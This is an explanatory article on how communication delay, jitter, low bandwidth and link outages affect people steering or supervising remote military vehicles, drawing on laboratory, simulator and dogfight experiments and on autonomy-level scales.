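# Communication Delay and Link Loss in the Supervision of Remote Military Vehicles

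## Remote vehicles, radio links and the ways a link degrades

A remote military vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no crew aboard, which a person controls or supervises from somewhere else. A data link, usually by radio and often through a satellite, carries commands to the vehicle and brings back video, position and other sensor readings. Signals take time to travel, a link can carry only so much data, and a hill or an enemy transmitter can cut it altogether. Research on delay goes back to the beginning of the 1960s, according to *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter on controlling robots at a distance (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016).

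### Teleoperation and supervisory control

In teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle directly from its sensor feed, as the operator of a bomb-disposal robot does with a joystick and a screen. In supervisory control, the person sets goals and intervenes when necessary, while the vehicle's automation handles moment-to-moment control. The Mars rovers are the standard example of supervisory control. Signals to Mars take minutes, so controllers on Earth define the goal of a movement and the rover reaches it using its own sensors. Shared control lies between the two, with the machine helping a person who is still steering. Niemeyer and colleagues note that practical systems often mix all three.

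The word "teleoperation" more commonly means direct, continuous control. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much to define the field, uses it more broadly in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* to mean any extension of a person's sensing and manipulation to a distant place, so he treats supervised control as one form of it.

Delay is a large part of why supervisory control exists. According to Sheridan, laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 that steering with a delay was difficult, and the same difficulty then appeared on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. Letting the remote machine handle fast reactions reduced the problem. It also helped where there was no delay, because a machine on the spot can avoid a collision or catch a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

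Steering a vehicle remotely and supervising it put very different traffic on the link. An operator who is steering needs continuous, current video and sends continuous corrections. A supervisor sends goals, constraints and contingency plans, and receives reports of progress and difficulty, with raw sensor data on request. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) follow Sheridan in listing five jobs for the supervisor: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The supervisor can finish the first two before the vehicle leaves, but monitoring and intervening depend on whatever link exists when something goes wrong.

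Researchers usually divide the range between full manual control and full autonomy into ten levels. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), and the 2010 Army review reprints a later version. The levels are as follows for a single ground vehicle that meets a fallen tree across its track.

| Level | Who decides and acts | The vehicle at the fallen tree |
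|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything | The operator spots the tree on the video and steers around it |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The screen shows every passable way round |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The screen shows one route, and the operator drives it |
| 5 | The computer acts once the operator approves | The vehicle waits, then drives the route itself |
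| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The vehicle sets off after, say, ten seconds |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the operator as necessary | The vehicle goes round and reports the detour |
| 8 | The computer informs the operator only if asked | The operator learns of the detour by asking |
| 9 | The computer informs the operator only if its program calls for it | The operator hears only if the software rates the detour important |
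| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the operator | The vehicle goes round and accepts no orders |

Teleoperation is level 1, and levels 2 to 4 still leave the driving to a person. Supervisory control begins at level 5 and diminishes towards level 9. At level 10 a person can watch but cannot intervene, which the Army review warns can lead to complacency. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most when the link is bad. If the link fails at level 5, no approval arrives and the vehicle stays where it is, whereas at level 6 no veto arrives and the vehicle goes ahead. One vehicle can also operate at several levels at once, for instance by steering itself at level 7 while needing approval at level 5 before it fires.

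The US Air Force is moving to a higher level of automation on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, because of delay. The satellite link is too slow for manual take-offs and landings, so the Air Force has kept crews near the runway to fly them over a direct line-of-sight radio link. *SLR*, an Air Force article by Munguia, describes a replacement in which an autopilot takes off and lands while a distant crew supervises. According to the article, the crew can intervene "immediately", but their commands have to cross the same satellite link that made manual landing impractical.

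### One command, out and back

Suppose a pilot in Nevada pushes the stick to turn a drone flying over another continent. Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, describes the signal's route in the 2022 article *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*. The command leaves the ground control station, crosses a terrestrial network, goes up to a satellite and comes down to the aircraft. The aircraft moves its control surfaces and begins to turn. Its camera captures a frame of the changed view, an encoder compresses the frame, and the data return along the same path. A decoder in Nevada unpacks the frame, and the monitor draws it at its next refresh. The round-trip delay is the time from the push on the stick to that refresh, excluding the pilot's reaction time.

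The radio link often accounts for only a small part of the total delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a total of about 500 milliseconds (ms) in a trial with a remotely driven vehicle on a 5G network. The network accounted for about 25 ms of this, with about 10 ms to deliver a command and about 15 ms to deliver a video frame. The monitor, which refreshed 60 times a second, added 8 ms on average. The camera and the vehicle's actuators, the parts that turn a command into movement, together accounted for nearly 400 ms.

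This is why a quoted latency means little unless the reader knows what it includes. Network latency covers only the transmission, while glass-to-glass latency runs from the camera lens to the screen and so includes delays from the frame rate, encoding and decoding. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) describes a test rig for measuring glass-to-glass latency, with an LED, a light sensor and a small processor that works with both. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) used a cruder method. The experimenters filmed two monitors showing the same clock, one directly and one through the video system, and read off the difference 100 times. The average was 202 ms, with a standard deviation of 32 ms and a possible error of up to 17 ms on any reading. A car at 30 km/h covers 1.7 metres in 202 ms, and the experimenters judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.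 Neither type of latency measures the full round trip, because both leave out the time the command takes to reach the vehicle and the time the vehicle takes to respond.

Over a satellite the balance changes. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 km, so a signal from the ground to the satellite and down again travels at least 72,000 km. At 300,000 km per second:

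$$t = \frac{72{,}000\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} = 0.24\ \text{s}$$

*Enhancing TCP Over Satellite Channels using Standard Mechanisms* (Allman, Glover and Sanchez, 1999), an internet engineering standard, gives the time for a signal to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down as 239.6 ms for a station directly beneath the satellite and 279.0 ms for one at the edge of its view. The command and the picture each make this trip, so the round trip takes at least 0.48 seconds, or 0.56 seconds from the edge. No equipment can shorten these times. If one such hop in each direction replaced the 5G network in the road trial, and nothing else changed, the total delay would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95 seconds.

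Thirtyacre puts the one-way delay for remotely piloted aircraft beyond line of sight at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, a range he takes from a 2005 Dutch defence research report. The round trip therefore takes 0.5 to 2.0 seconds. A one-way delay of 0.25 seconds leaves only a hundredth of a second for everything except the satellite hop, and a station at the edge of the satellite's view could not achieve it. That delay is believable for a stick command of a few bytes and a well-placed satellite, but much less so for video. When the delay is 1.0 second, about three-quarters of it comes from sources other than the satellite hop. Allman and colleagues name the likely ones: other links on the route, queues in the gateways between networks, processing on board the satellite, and extra hops, each of which adds another 0.24 seconds.

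Some reported delays are much longer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, the commander of a Predator squadron blamed a six-second satellite delay for the need to keep a crew near the runway. This is one officer's remark, with no account of how the delay was measured, so it is a poor basis for a typical value, but a delay that long is possible. A German robot aboard the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, while a later one on the International Space Station, with a direct link to its operators, had a delay of about 20 ms. Both were in low orbit, and the signal's route accounted for far more of the difference than the distance to the robot.

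Using satellites in low orbit removes most of the minimum delay set by distance. The propagation delay to one is at most about 20 ms, according to RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018), which corrected a figure of 80 ms in the 1999 standard. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports a network round-trip time of 40 to 50 ms for a drone carrying a Starlink terminal near Catania. General Atomics, which builds the MQ-9, flew one with a low-orbit link in December 2022 and claimed that the link significantly reduces latency, according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). Most of the remaining delay then comes from cameras, encoders and actuators, as it did in the 5G trial.

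### Five faults

A link can degrade in several ways. With a fixed delay, everything arrives late by the same amount. With a variable delay, or jitter, the amount changes, so two signals sent a tenth of a second apart may arrive together or half a second apart. With low bandwidth, the link carries too few bits per second for the picture the operator wants. *Human-Robot Interface*, an earlier Army review (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), gives the bits needed per second as the frame rate times the number of pixels times the bits per pixel. An uncompressed grey picture of 640 by 480 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, needs about 74 megabits per second. The video in the 2026 road trial ran at 1.4 megabits per second. Compression makes such low rates possible, but encoding and decoding add delay, so a designer can trade bandwidth against delay.

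An outage is a period in which no command or sensor data passes. An intermittent link has repeated outages with working periods between them. An operator can expect contact to return on an intermittent link and plan around the outages, but cannot count on this in an isolated outage.

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) makes the differences concrete.

| Fault | What the operator's screen shows at 10 m/s | Does jamming cause it? | Do distance or terrain? |
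|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay, 0.5 s each way | Smooth video of a place 5 m behind the vehicle; a command to stop arrives another 5 m on, plus the reaction time | Not directly | Distance does; terrain does if it forces a detour by satellite |
| Variable delay, 0.25 to 1.0 s each way | Video that stalls and lurches, anywhere from 2.5 to 10 m behind | Yes | Yes |
| Low bandwidth, 2 frames a second | A new still image every 5 m | Yes | Yes |
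| Intermittent link, 10 s on and 30 s off | Video for 100 m, then nothing for 300 m, over and over | Yes | Mostly terrain |
| Outage of 2 minutes | The last frame, frozen, for up to 1,200 m if the vehicle keeps going | Yes | Yes |

The 2006 review names distance, obstacles and electronic jamming together as threats to signal strength, and a standard result of communication theory shows why their effects look so alike. The greatest rate at which a link can carry data without error is

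$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N + J}\right)$$

where $B$ is the width of the radio channel, $S$ the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, $N$ the natural noise there and $J$ the power of the jammer. Distance and terrain shrink $S$. A jammer leaves $S$ alone and adds $J$. Take a channel 5 megahertz wide in which the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise: the limit is 20 megabits per second. Double the distance in open air and the signal falls to a quarter, which brings the limit down to about 11. Leave the vehicle where it is and add a jammer ten times as strong as the signal, and the limit is below 0.7, about half of what the road trial's video needed. Real radios fail well before the theoretical limit.

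Jamming causes a variable delay when a system resends data that interference has destroyed. Over a geostationary satellite, the request and the second copy add at least 0.48 seconds. Jamming does not add a fixed delay unless it pushes the traffic onto a longer route. Other systems skip the missing data and carry on. The 2026 road trial used both methods, sending commands by TCP, an internet protocol that resends lost data, and video by UDP, which does not. On such a system, a single burst of interference can delay a command and leave a gap in the video.

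Jamming acts on a receiver, so it can affect one direction of a link more than the other. A jammer close to the vehicle may block incoming commands while the vehicle's video still reaches the operator, who sees that the vehicle is not responding.

Links often degrade without enemy action. The drone near Catania had delay spikes every 13 seconds and occasionally lost packets, probably as its terminal switched between satellites, and fast manoeuvres could cut its data rate severely. *The Starlink Robot* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a ground robot fitted with a satellite terminal, calls the behaviour of such links under motion and obstruction "poorly understood". In the 2006 report, Chen and colleagues summarise a review of 15 types of unmanned ground vehicle, which found that communication was worst where the operator had no line of sight to the vehicle. Limited bandwidth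 troubled military users more than others because military rules restrict which frequencies a unit may use. Operators also often lost the picture because of mud on the lens or changing light, so a blank screen doesn't always mean the link has failed.

These faults matter a good deal for mosaic warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which commanders combine many small, mostly unmanned units and recombine them during an operation. Under its division of labour, called human command and machine control, commanders set the tasks and software assigns units and methods. A commander with dozens of units cannot steer each one, and when an enemy is jamming, contact with any one of them may last seconds and then be lost for minutes. Supervision is therefore intermittent even if nobody planned it that way, and the concept works only if the units behave acceptably during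 the gaps and the commander can grasp, in each short contact, what has changed since the last.

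## How a fixed delay affects a person controlling a vehicle directly

With a fixed delay, every video frame and command still arrives, but late. Operators cannot predict exactly what the vehicle will do, so they have to correct errors as they appear on the screen, which they always see late. If an operator steers continuously, the corrections can make the errors bigger. If the operator stops after each small movement to see the result, the errors stay small, but the work can take many times longer.

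### Why late corrections make steering unstable

Take an operator trying to hold a vehicle on a line. The further off the line the vehicle appears to be, the faster the operator brings it back. If $e(t)$ is the vehicle's real distance from the line at time $t$, and the operator acts on what was true $T$ seconds ago, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -w\,e(t-T)$$

Here $w$, in radians per second, measures how hard the operator corrects. At $w = 3$, an apparent error of 1 metre prompts a return at 3 metres per second. $T$ is the total delay, meaning the operator's reaction time plus the round-trip delay. The vehicle settles on the line only if

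$$wT < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

At the limit, the vehicle swings from side to side indefinitely. Each full swing takes $4T$, so the operator sees the vehicle's position a quarter of a swing late. When the screen shows the vehicle at its furthest left, it is actually crossing the line. The operator therefore pushes hardest to the right as it crosses, which carries it equally far to the other side. With a longer delay or a harder push, each swing is larger than the one before.

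With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and no link delay, the limit on $w$ is about 6.3 radians per second. A round-trip delay of 0.5 seconds, about what the 2026 road trial measured, raises $T$ to 0.75 seconds and cuts the limit to about 2.1.

Suppose the vehicle is 1 metre to the left of the line and the operator corrects at 3 radians per second. Without the link delay, the vehicle overshoots the line by about 0.25 metres and settles. With the link delay, the screen shows the full 1 metre error for the first 0.75 seconds, while the vehicle moves 2.25 metres to the right. It keeps going until it is 1.75 metres to the right of the line, and the next swing to the left is larger still. The operator can restore the original path by correcting a third as hard, at 1 radian per second, but the vehicle then takes three times as long to follow it.

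This model is very simple. A steering wheel sets how fast a car turns rather than how fast it moves sideways, which adds lag and lowers the limit. But the limit holds only for someone who reacts purely to the error on the screen. People can also learn to allow for the commands they have just sent, and a predictive display does part of that calculation for them.

Pilots do run into the oscillation, though. Thirtyacre (2021), in *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency*, the dissertation behind his later article, first tested his fighter simulator with three expert pilots. Delays of 1.5 seconds or more commonly produced severe pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's own corrections drive the swings, and the aircraft hit the ground in several flights with delays of 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. On the simple model, a delay of 1.5 seconds plus 0.25 seconds of reaction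 time puts the limit at about 0.9 radians per second, where each swing lasts 7 seconds, which is very slow for a pilot making corrections in a dogfight.

### Move-and-wait

Instead of steering continuously, the operator can make a small movement without waiting to see its effect, stop, and let the screen catch up before deciding on the next movement. Because the vehicle is still during the wait, the picture becomes accurate, and the operator never corrects an error that has already changed.

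Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured what this costs. Their operators used a remote hand that moved in two directions to reach and grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. They could see the remote hand clearly but not the control they were moving. Sheridan and Ferrell found that they could predict the time a task would take with delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. In essence, the prediction is

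$$t = t_0 + N\,(t_r + t_d)$$

where $t_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ the number of corrective movements, $t_r$ a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and $t_d$ the delay. A further wait, for instance to confirm the final grasp, adds one more delay.

Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without delay and needs four corrective movements, each of which adds the length of the delay plus 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 1.0 second, the task takes 5 + 4 × 1.2 = 9.8 seconds. With 2.1 seconds it takes 14.2, and with 3.2 seconds it takes 18.6. The operator's hand moves as fast as before, and all of the extra time is spent waiting.

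Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, went on to study more complex tasks. Most of his operators adopted move-and-wait spontaneously, and he could again predict their times accurately. The time rose linearly with the number of waits, which rose linearly with the difficulty of the task. He measured difficulty as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to be moved to the margin of error allowed at the end. Moving a gripper 64 cm to within 4 cm gives a ratio of 16, or four doublings, and moving it to within 2 cm gives 32, or five. Each halving of the margin therefore adds the same number of waits, and each wait adds the full delay to the time.

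Ferrell's remote hand could only grip and move in two directions. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, repeated the test on a mechanical arm that could move and rotate in every direction. Black delayed the camera's picture by 3.5 seconds by recording it on one video recorder and playing the same tape back on a second recorder 26 inches further along. Three students who had never used such an arm practised for four and a half hours. In 360 trials, half of them with the delay, they then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg.

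All three students used move-and-wait, although nobody had told them about it. Tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay as without it. Black considered this ratio a coincidence, since a different delay would have given a different ratio. Completion time again increased linearly with the number of waits, and each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. If waiting accounts for all the extra time, a task that takes 5 seconds without delay and 50 with it contains about a dozen waits.

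The delay slowed some parts of a task more than others. Black separately timed getting hold of the object, carrying it and positioning it. With a delay, positioning took up a larger share of the total time and carrying took up a smaller one. The students carried the object with a few large, careless moves, then positioned it with many small ones, each followed by a wait. In the plate task, Black reduced the clearance between peg and hole from half an inch to an eighth. The tighter fit significantly increased positioning time with a delay but not without one. So a tolerance that causes no trouble in a bench test can become a serious problem over a slow link.

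Waiting also caused problems. The students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and their hands drifted, sometimes just from breathing. Black recommended a brake to lock the control during waits. Without delay, the students had compensated for the flat television picture by moving the object quickly back and forth until it looked right, but they could not do this when they had to wait 3.5 seconds to see the result of each movement. When a student accidentally pressed the gripper into the table, he could go through several rounds of moving and waiting before he found out why the arm would not move.

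Move-and-wait works only when the task allows extra time. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* describes a remote surgery experiment in which people traced a path with a remote instrument. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, they began to move and pause, which kept them accurate but took longer. The experimenters then imposed a pace and a time limit to prevent this. With these limits, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

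For a ground vehicle, move-and-wait means driving a short distance, then stopping to wait. A robot driving at 2 metres per second covers 100 metres in 50 seconds without stopping. With a round-trip delay of 2 seconds and an operator who reacts in 0.25 seconds, each wait adds 2.25 seconds. If the operator can safely drive 5 metres at a time, there are 20 waits and the trip takes 95 seconds. If rubble limits the operator to 1 metre at a time, there are 100 waits and the trip takes 275 seconds, with the robot standing still for more than four-fifths of it. This may be acceptable in a rescue, but under fire it makes the robot an easy target. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot use move-and-wait because it has to keep moving to stay up.

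### Driving with less than a second of delay

When the delay is under about a second, people usually keep steering continuously, so experimenters measure how fast and how accurately they drive. Two simulator experiments from 2025 cover this range, both with fixed delays on the commands only. The effect of a fixed delay depends only on the total of the command and video delays, so an operator whose commands take half a second to arrive is in the same position as one who sees everything half a second late.

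In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Chen who led the Army reviews) had 10 people use a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route as quickly and accurately as they could. The delay ranged from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. As it grew, the operators drove more slowly and strayed further from the route, and both effects were large. When each delay was compared with the next one up, the first statistically significant change in both speed and accuracy was between 200 and 300 ms.

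Chen and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Three signals that earlier research had linked to mental workload changed significantly between delays of 100 and 200 ms, one step before driving performance did. The participants may already have been working harder at 200 ms to drive almost as well as they had at shorter delays. If so, measures of driving alone miss part of the delay's effect, and an operator working hard to cope with a delay has less attention for other tasks.

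Neither speed nor brain activity changed significantly between 400 and 500 ms, and Chen and colleagues conclude that people reach the limit of their ability to compensate at about 400 ms. The evidence for this is weak, because their best estimate of the fall in speed between 400 and 500 ms is about 60 per cent of the fall between 200 and 300 ms, and ten people are too few to show whether speed levelled off or kept falling by that much. They report no comparison of accuracy between 400 and 500 ms. They recommend 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, although speed and accuracy had both fallen at delays well below that.

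Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested a harder manoeuvre and a wider range of delays. Twenty licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car through a double lane change marked with cones. Each drove it five times at each of seven delays, for a total of 700 runs.

| Delay | Average time through the course | Path error, relative to no delay | Significance test against no delay |
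|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 5.4 s | 1.0 | |
| 100 ms | 6.2 s | 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| 200 ms | 6.6 s | 1.0 | p = 0.99 |
| 300 ms | 6.6 s | 1.0 | p = 1.00 |
| 400 ms | 6.5 s | 1.2 | p = 0.49 |
| 500 ms | 5.7 s | 1.6 | p < 0.001 |
| 900 ms | 5.4 s | 3.7 | p < 0.001 |

(For 900 ms the paper's overall table gives a time of 3.36 seconds. This must be a misprint, because all three groups into which it divides the drivers averaged more than 5 seconds. The 5.4 in the table above is their weighted average.)

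Lim and colleagues conclude that performance holds up at delays of up to 300 ms. This is true of path error, but drivers took about a fifth longer at 200 and 300 ms than with no delay, so they were already slowing down to stay accurate, as the people in the surgery experiment did. At 500 ms slowing down no longer kept them accurate, and at 900 ms they no longer seemed to be trying. They drove as fast as they had with no delay, went far off the course, and hit few cones because the car had left the track where the cones stood. Lim and colleagues interpret this as drivers giving up and just wanting to reach the end once they felt that control was impossible. Hitting simulated cones does no real damage, and someone driving a real vehicle might well stop instead. Collision counts or completion times alone would have made the worst condition look better than it was.

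The four drivers with more than ten years' experience were more accurate than the others with no delay and at most of the shorter delays, but at 900 ms they were as far off the course as everyone else. Four drivers are too few to show whether experience helps, but the pattern fits the stability limit, because even a driver skilled at judging the error on the screen sees it late.

### Why the first significant difference is not a threshold

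The delay at which a difference first becomes statistically significant depends heavily on how many people took part, so these two experiments don't establish a threshold of about 300 ms below which delay does no harm.

Experiments of different sizes can report different delays at which performance starts to fall, even if performance declines steadily from zero delay. Suppose every 100 ms of delay lowers an operator's score by an average of 2 points out of 100, with no threshold, and the loss varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. If an experimenter compares each delay with no delay, the average loss must be about 7 points to count as significant with 10 people, about 3 points with 40 people and about 1.6 with 160. So the first experiment will typically report that performance starts to fall at 400 ms, the second at 200 ms and the third at 100 ms.

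The estimated threshold also depends on which delays are compared. Chen and colleagues compared each delay with its neighbour, while the table above compares every delay with none. When compared with no delay, Lim and colleagues' drivers did not become significantly less accurate until 500 ms. Lim and colleagues nevertheless place the start of the decline between 300 and 400 ms, partly because the p-value fell from 1 to 0.49. A p-value of 0.49 is not evidence of either a decline or safety. Average error at 400 ms was about a fifth higher than with no delay, and the results do not establish whether that was due to chance. The p-values are also unreliable because the test treats the 700 runs as independent, although each driver contributed 35 of them.

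Designers need to learn from such experiments how much performance is lost at each delay, and how uncertain that estimate is. The maximum acceptable delay then depends on how much loss the task can tolerate. A path error 60 per cent larger than normal might be acceptable for a robot carrying water along a wide track, while a 20 per cent increase might be too much for one driving beside a column of soldiers.

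### Simulated dogfights

Thirtyacre's main experiment tested delay in close air combat, the opposite extreme from a robot on a track. The participants were 29 active-duty F-15, F-16, F-22 and F-35 pilots, all highly experienced. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and fought 12 one-against-one engagements, 348 in total, against a computer-controlled aircraft set to its expert level. Six of each pilot's fights were high-speed, with the two aircraft starting 3.5 nautical miles apart and flying at each other at 450 knots. In the other six they started side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots. The delay was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 or 1.25 seconds, in an order that varied between pilots, and the pilots did not know which delay they had.

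Thirtyacre calculated a combat score from the positions of the two aircraft at three moments, 15 seconds apart, near the end of each fight, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means the pilot is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 means the reverse. He excluded one pilot, who had lost sight of the opponent in several fights and sometimes hit the ground, which left 28 pilots and 336 engagements.

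| Delay | Average score, high-speed fights | Average score, low-speed fights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 s | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 s | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 s | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.0 s | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 s | 0.133 | 0.189 |

At 1.25 seconds the score was 0.406 lower than with no delay in the high-speed fights and 0.470 lower in the low-speed ones. At 0.25 seconds the drop was small and not significant, and the pilots often did not notice the delay. A round trip over a geostationary satellite link takes at least 0.48 seconds, so the delay for a pilot using one would start at about the third row of the table and move further down as equipment added to it.

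The table also illustrates the statistical problem above. At a delay of 0.5 seconds, the score had fallen by 0.152 in the high-speed fights and 0.091 in the low-speed fights, but only the low-speed drop was statistically significant, because scores in the high-speed fights varied more from pilot to pilot. Anyone who looked only at significance would conclude that half a second does no harm in a high-speed fight, even though the measured loss was larger there.

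In the high-speed fights, scores did not differ significantly among delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds. Thirtyacre attributes this to the geometry of the fight, which becomes a long, steady turn after the two aircraft pass each other. The pilot banks the aircraft once and then mostly adjusts how hard it turns, and a delay is perceptible only while the pilot is changing something. In a low-speed fight, the pilot has to keep rolling the aircraft to point its lift in a new direction, and the delay can hurt performance on each roll. Thirtyacre therefore advises pilots with a delay of more than 0.25 seconds to choose the high-speed fight.

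The explanation is plausible, and his observations during the fights and his review of the recordings support it. The plateau itself is less certain. With 28 pilots and scores that varied this much, a moderate decline between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds could easily go undetected. The score was also slightly higher at 1.0 second than at 0.75, which is unlikely to be an effect of the extra delay. It then fell by 0.209 between 1.0 and 1.25 seconds, so even if the plateau is real, it ends before 1.25 seconds.

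The way the pilots lost control matches the two mechanisms described earlier. At short delays they rolled too far or not far enough. As the delay grew, they sometimes ended up rolled in the opposite direction from the one they wanted. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their airspeed also swung widely, because the throttle and speed brakes were on the same delayed link. They spent most of their time working out where they were pointing, choosing a correction and making it, and only occasionally checked on the opponent. Thirtyacre calls this a "dynamic move-and-wait"; the aircraft kept flying while the pilots waited.

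The pilots' average score stayed above zero even at the longest delay, but Thirtyacre had deliberately given them a much better aircraft than their opponent's, since an uncrewed fighter can turn harder than a human body can tolerate. They pulled up to 11.0 g against the opponent's maximum of 7.3, and they used this advantage most when the delay had put them in a bad position. He therefore warns against treating the scores themselves as a forecast and recommends comparing the scores with and without delay. Two evenly matched aircraft and pilots would score about zero, so if a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered one pilot's score by 0.406, that pilot would be in a highly defensive position and would probably lose.

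That step assumes the loss would be the same in an equal aircraft, which the experiment did not test. The loss may well be larger, because a pilot without the spare performance cannot use it to recover from mistakes the delay causes. The score also measures only position. There were no missiles, and Thirtyacre himself expects that swarms, autonomous aircraft and directed-energy weapons will make the classic dogfight rare. Pilots also varied a great deal. One scored 0.668 at 1.25 seconds, better than the average pilot did with no delay, so technique may matter more than the averages suggest.

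### What makes a task sensitive to delay

Errors appear more quickly at higher speeds. If a track bends left and then right every 40 metres, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second completes a pair of bends in 4 seconds, which requires steering at about 1.6 radians per second. In the simple model, an operator with half a second of link delay can correct at no more than 2.1 radians per second and becomes badly unsteady well below that limit. At 5 metres per second, the same track requires only 0.8 radians per second. Lim and colleagues cite earlier simulator work in which a delay of only 170 ms seriously worsened driving at a higher speed. Operators naturally respond by slowing down, as participants in both 2025 experiments did. Speed matters less when there is room for error. A drone cruising at 80 metres per second travels 60 metres in 0.75 seconds, which does no harm if nothing is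 near it.

The more precise the task, the less error it can tolerate. A robot 60 cm wide going through a doorway 80 cm wide has 10 cm of clearance on each side. If it is pointing 5 degrees off course and moving at 1 metre per second, it drifts sideways by 6.5 cm in the 0.75 seconds before the operator's correction takes effect, and gets through. At 2 metres per second it drifts 13 cm and hits the frame. On a road with a metre to spare on each side, neither drift would matter. Black's plate task showed the same effect with a peg and a hole.

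A target that moves on its own takes away the operator's remaining defences. A road stays where it is, so a driver can look ahead and start to turn early, and can stop if in doubt. An opponent or a fleeing car gives little warning, and it does not wait. If a target suddenly accelerates at $a$, then after a total delay of $T$ it is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$$

from where it would otherwise have been, so doubling the delay quadruples the error. An aircraft that begins a 7.3 g turn is about 2 metres off its old path after 0.25 seconds, the reaction time of a pilot on board. For a pilot with a further 1.25 seconds of link delay it is about 80 metres off. Predictability counts for as much as movement here. An opponent in a steady turn moves fast, but the pilot can anticipate where it will be, which may be why delay did less damage in the high-speed fights.

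The same aircraft on the same link can therefore be easy to fly at one moment and impossible at the next. With a round-trip delay of 2 seconds, an operator can fly a drone in a wide circle above a building for hours, because the building does not move and the drone has kilometres of empty air around it. Landing manually over the same link requires accuracy within metres, and the pilot cannot slow below stall speed, which is why the Air Force kept crews beside the runway. An operator following a motorcycle through a town by hand must keep the camera on a target that may turn at any corner, and by the time the turn appears on the screen, the motorcycle is already down the side street.

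## Irregular delay, dropped frames and poor video

An operator can adapt to a fixed delay because the same command always takes effect after the same time. On many military links, however, the delay varies, frames go missing, and the video that does arrive may be jerky, coarse or too narrow in its field of view. Engineers can often reduce one of these faults by making another worse. For example, waiting for a late frame adds delay, while discarding it leaves a gap. The best choice depends on how much each fault hinders the operator.

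### Why a changing delay is harder to learn

Valascho and Czerniak (2017), in *The Effect of MTU Size on Internet-Controlled Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, explain that operators who don't use move-and-wait cope with a constant delay by getting a feel for it and acting that much earlier. This no longer works if the delay changes.

Suppose an operator wants to turn a robot travelling at 5 metres per second into an alley. If the total delay is a constant 1 second, the operator can give the command 5 metres early and the robot will turn at the alley. If the delay varies between 0.25 and 1.75 seconds, with the same average, the same command turns the robot anywhere from 3.75 metres before the alley to 3.75 metres beyond it. Practice helps only a little, since the best the operator can do is aim for the average.

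A changing delay also makes it harder for operators to learn from their mistakes. When the robot overshoots, the operator can't tell whether the command was too strong or the link was slow. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) describes a mild version of this confusion at MIT, where people moved a simulated block on a computer screen. At first they made errors because they could not distinguish a transmission delay from the sluggishness of a heavy load. Both stayed constant within a run, so the operators could learn them, but an irregular delay changes before operators can use what they have learned.

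Operators also commonly over-steer and repeat commands when the delay is unpredictable, according to the 2006 Army review by Chen and colleagues. An operator commands a 10-degree turn, sees nothing happen and repeats the command. When the video catches up, the vehicle has turned 20 degrees.

Researchers have explained why irregular delay harms performance more often than they have measured the harm. In one experiment in the Army review, people grasped and placed virtual objects, and their performance fell once the standard deviation of the delay exceeded 82 ms. Placing suffered more than grasping because people had to check the result more often. Another research group in the review suggested that a short variable delay could do more harm than a longer fixed one. Chen and colleagues added that the effect of jitter on remote perception had not yet been established. Twenty years later, *Feasibility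 Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* still relies on earlier work for the claim that operators tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones.

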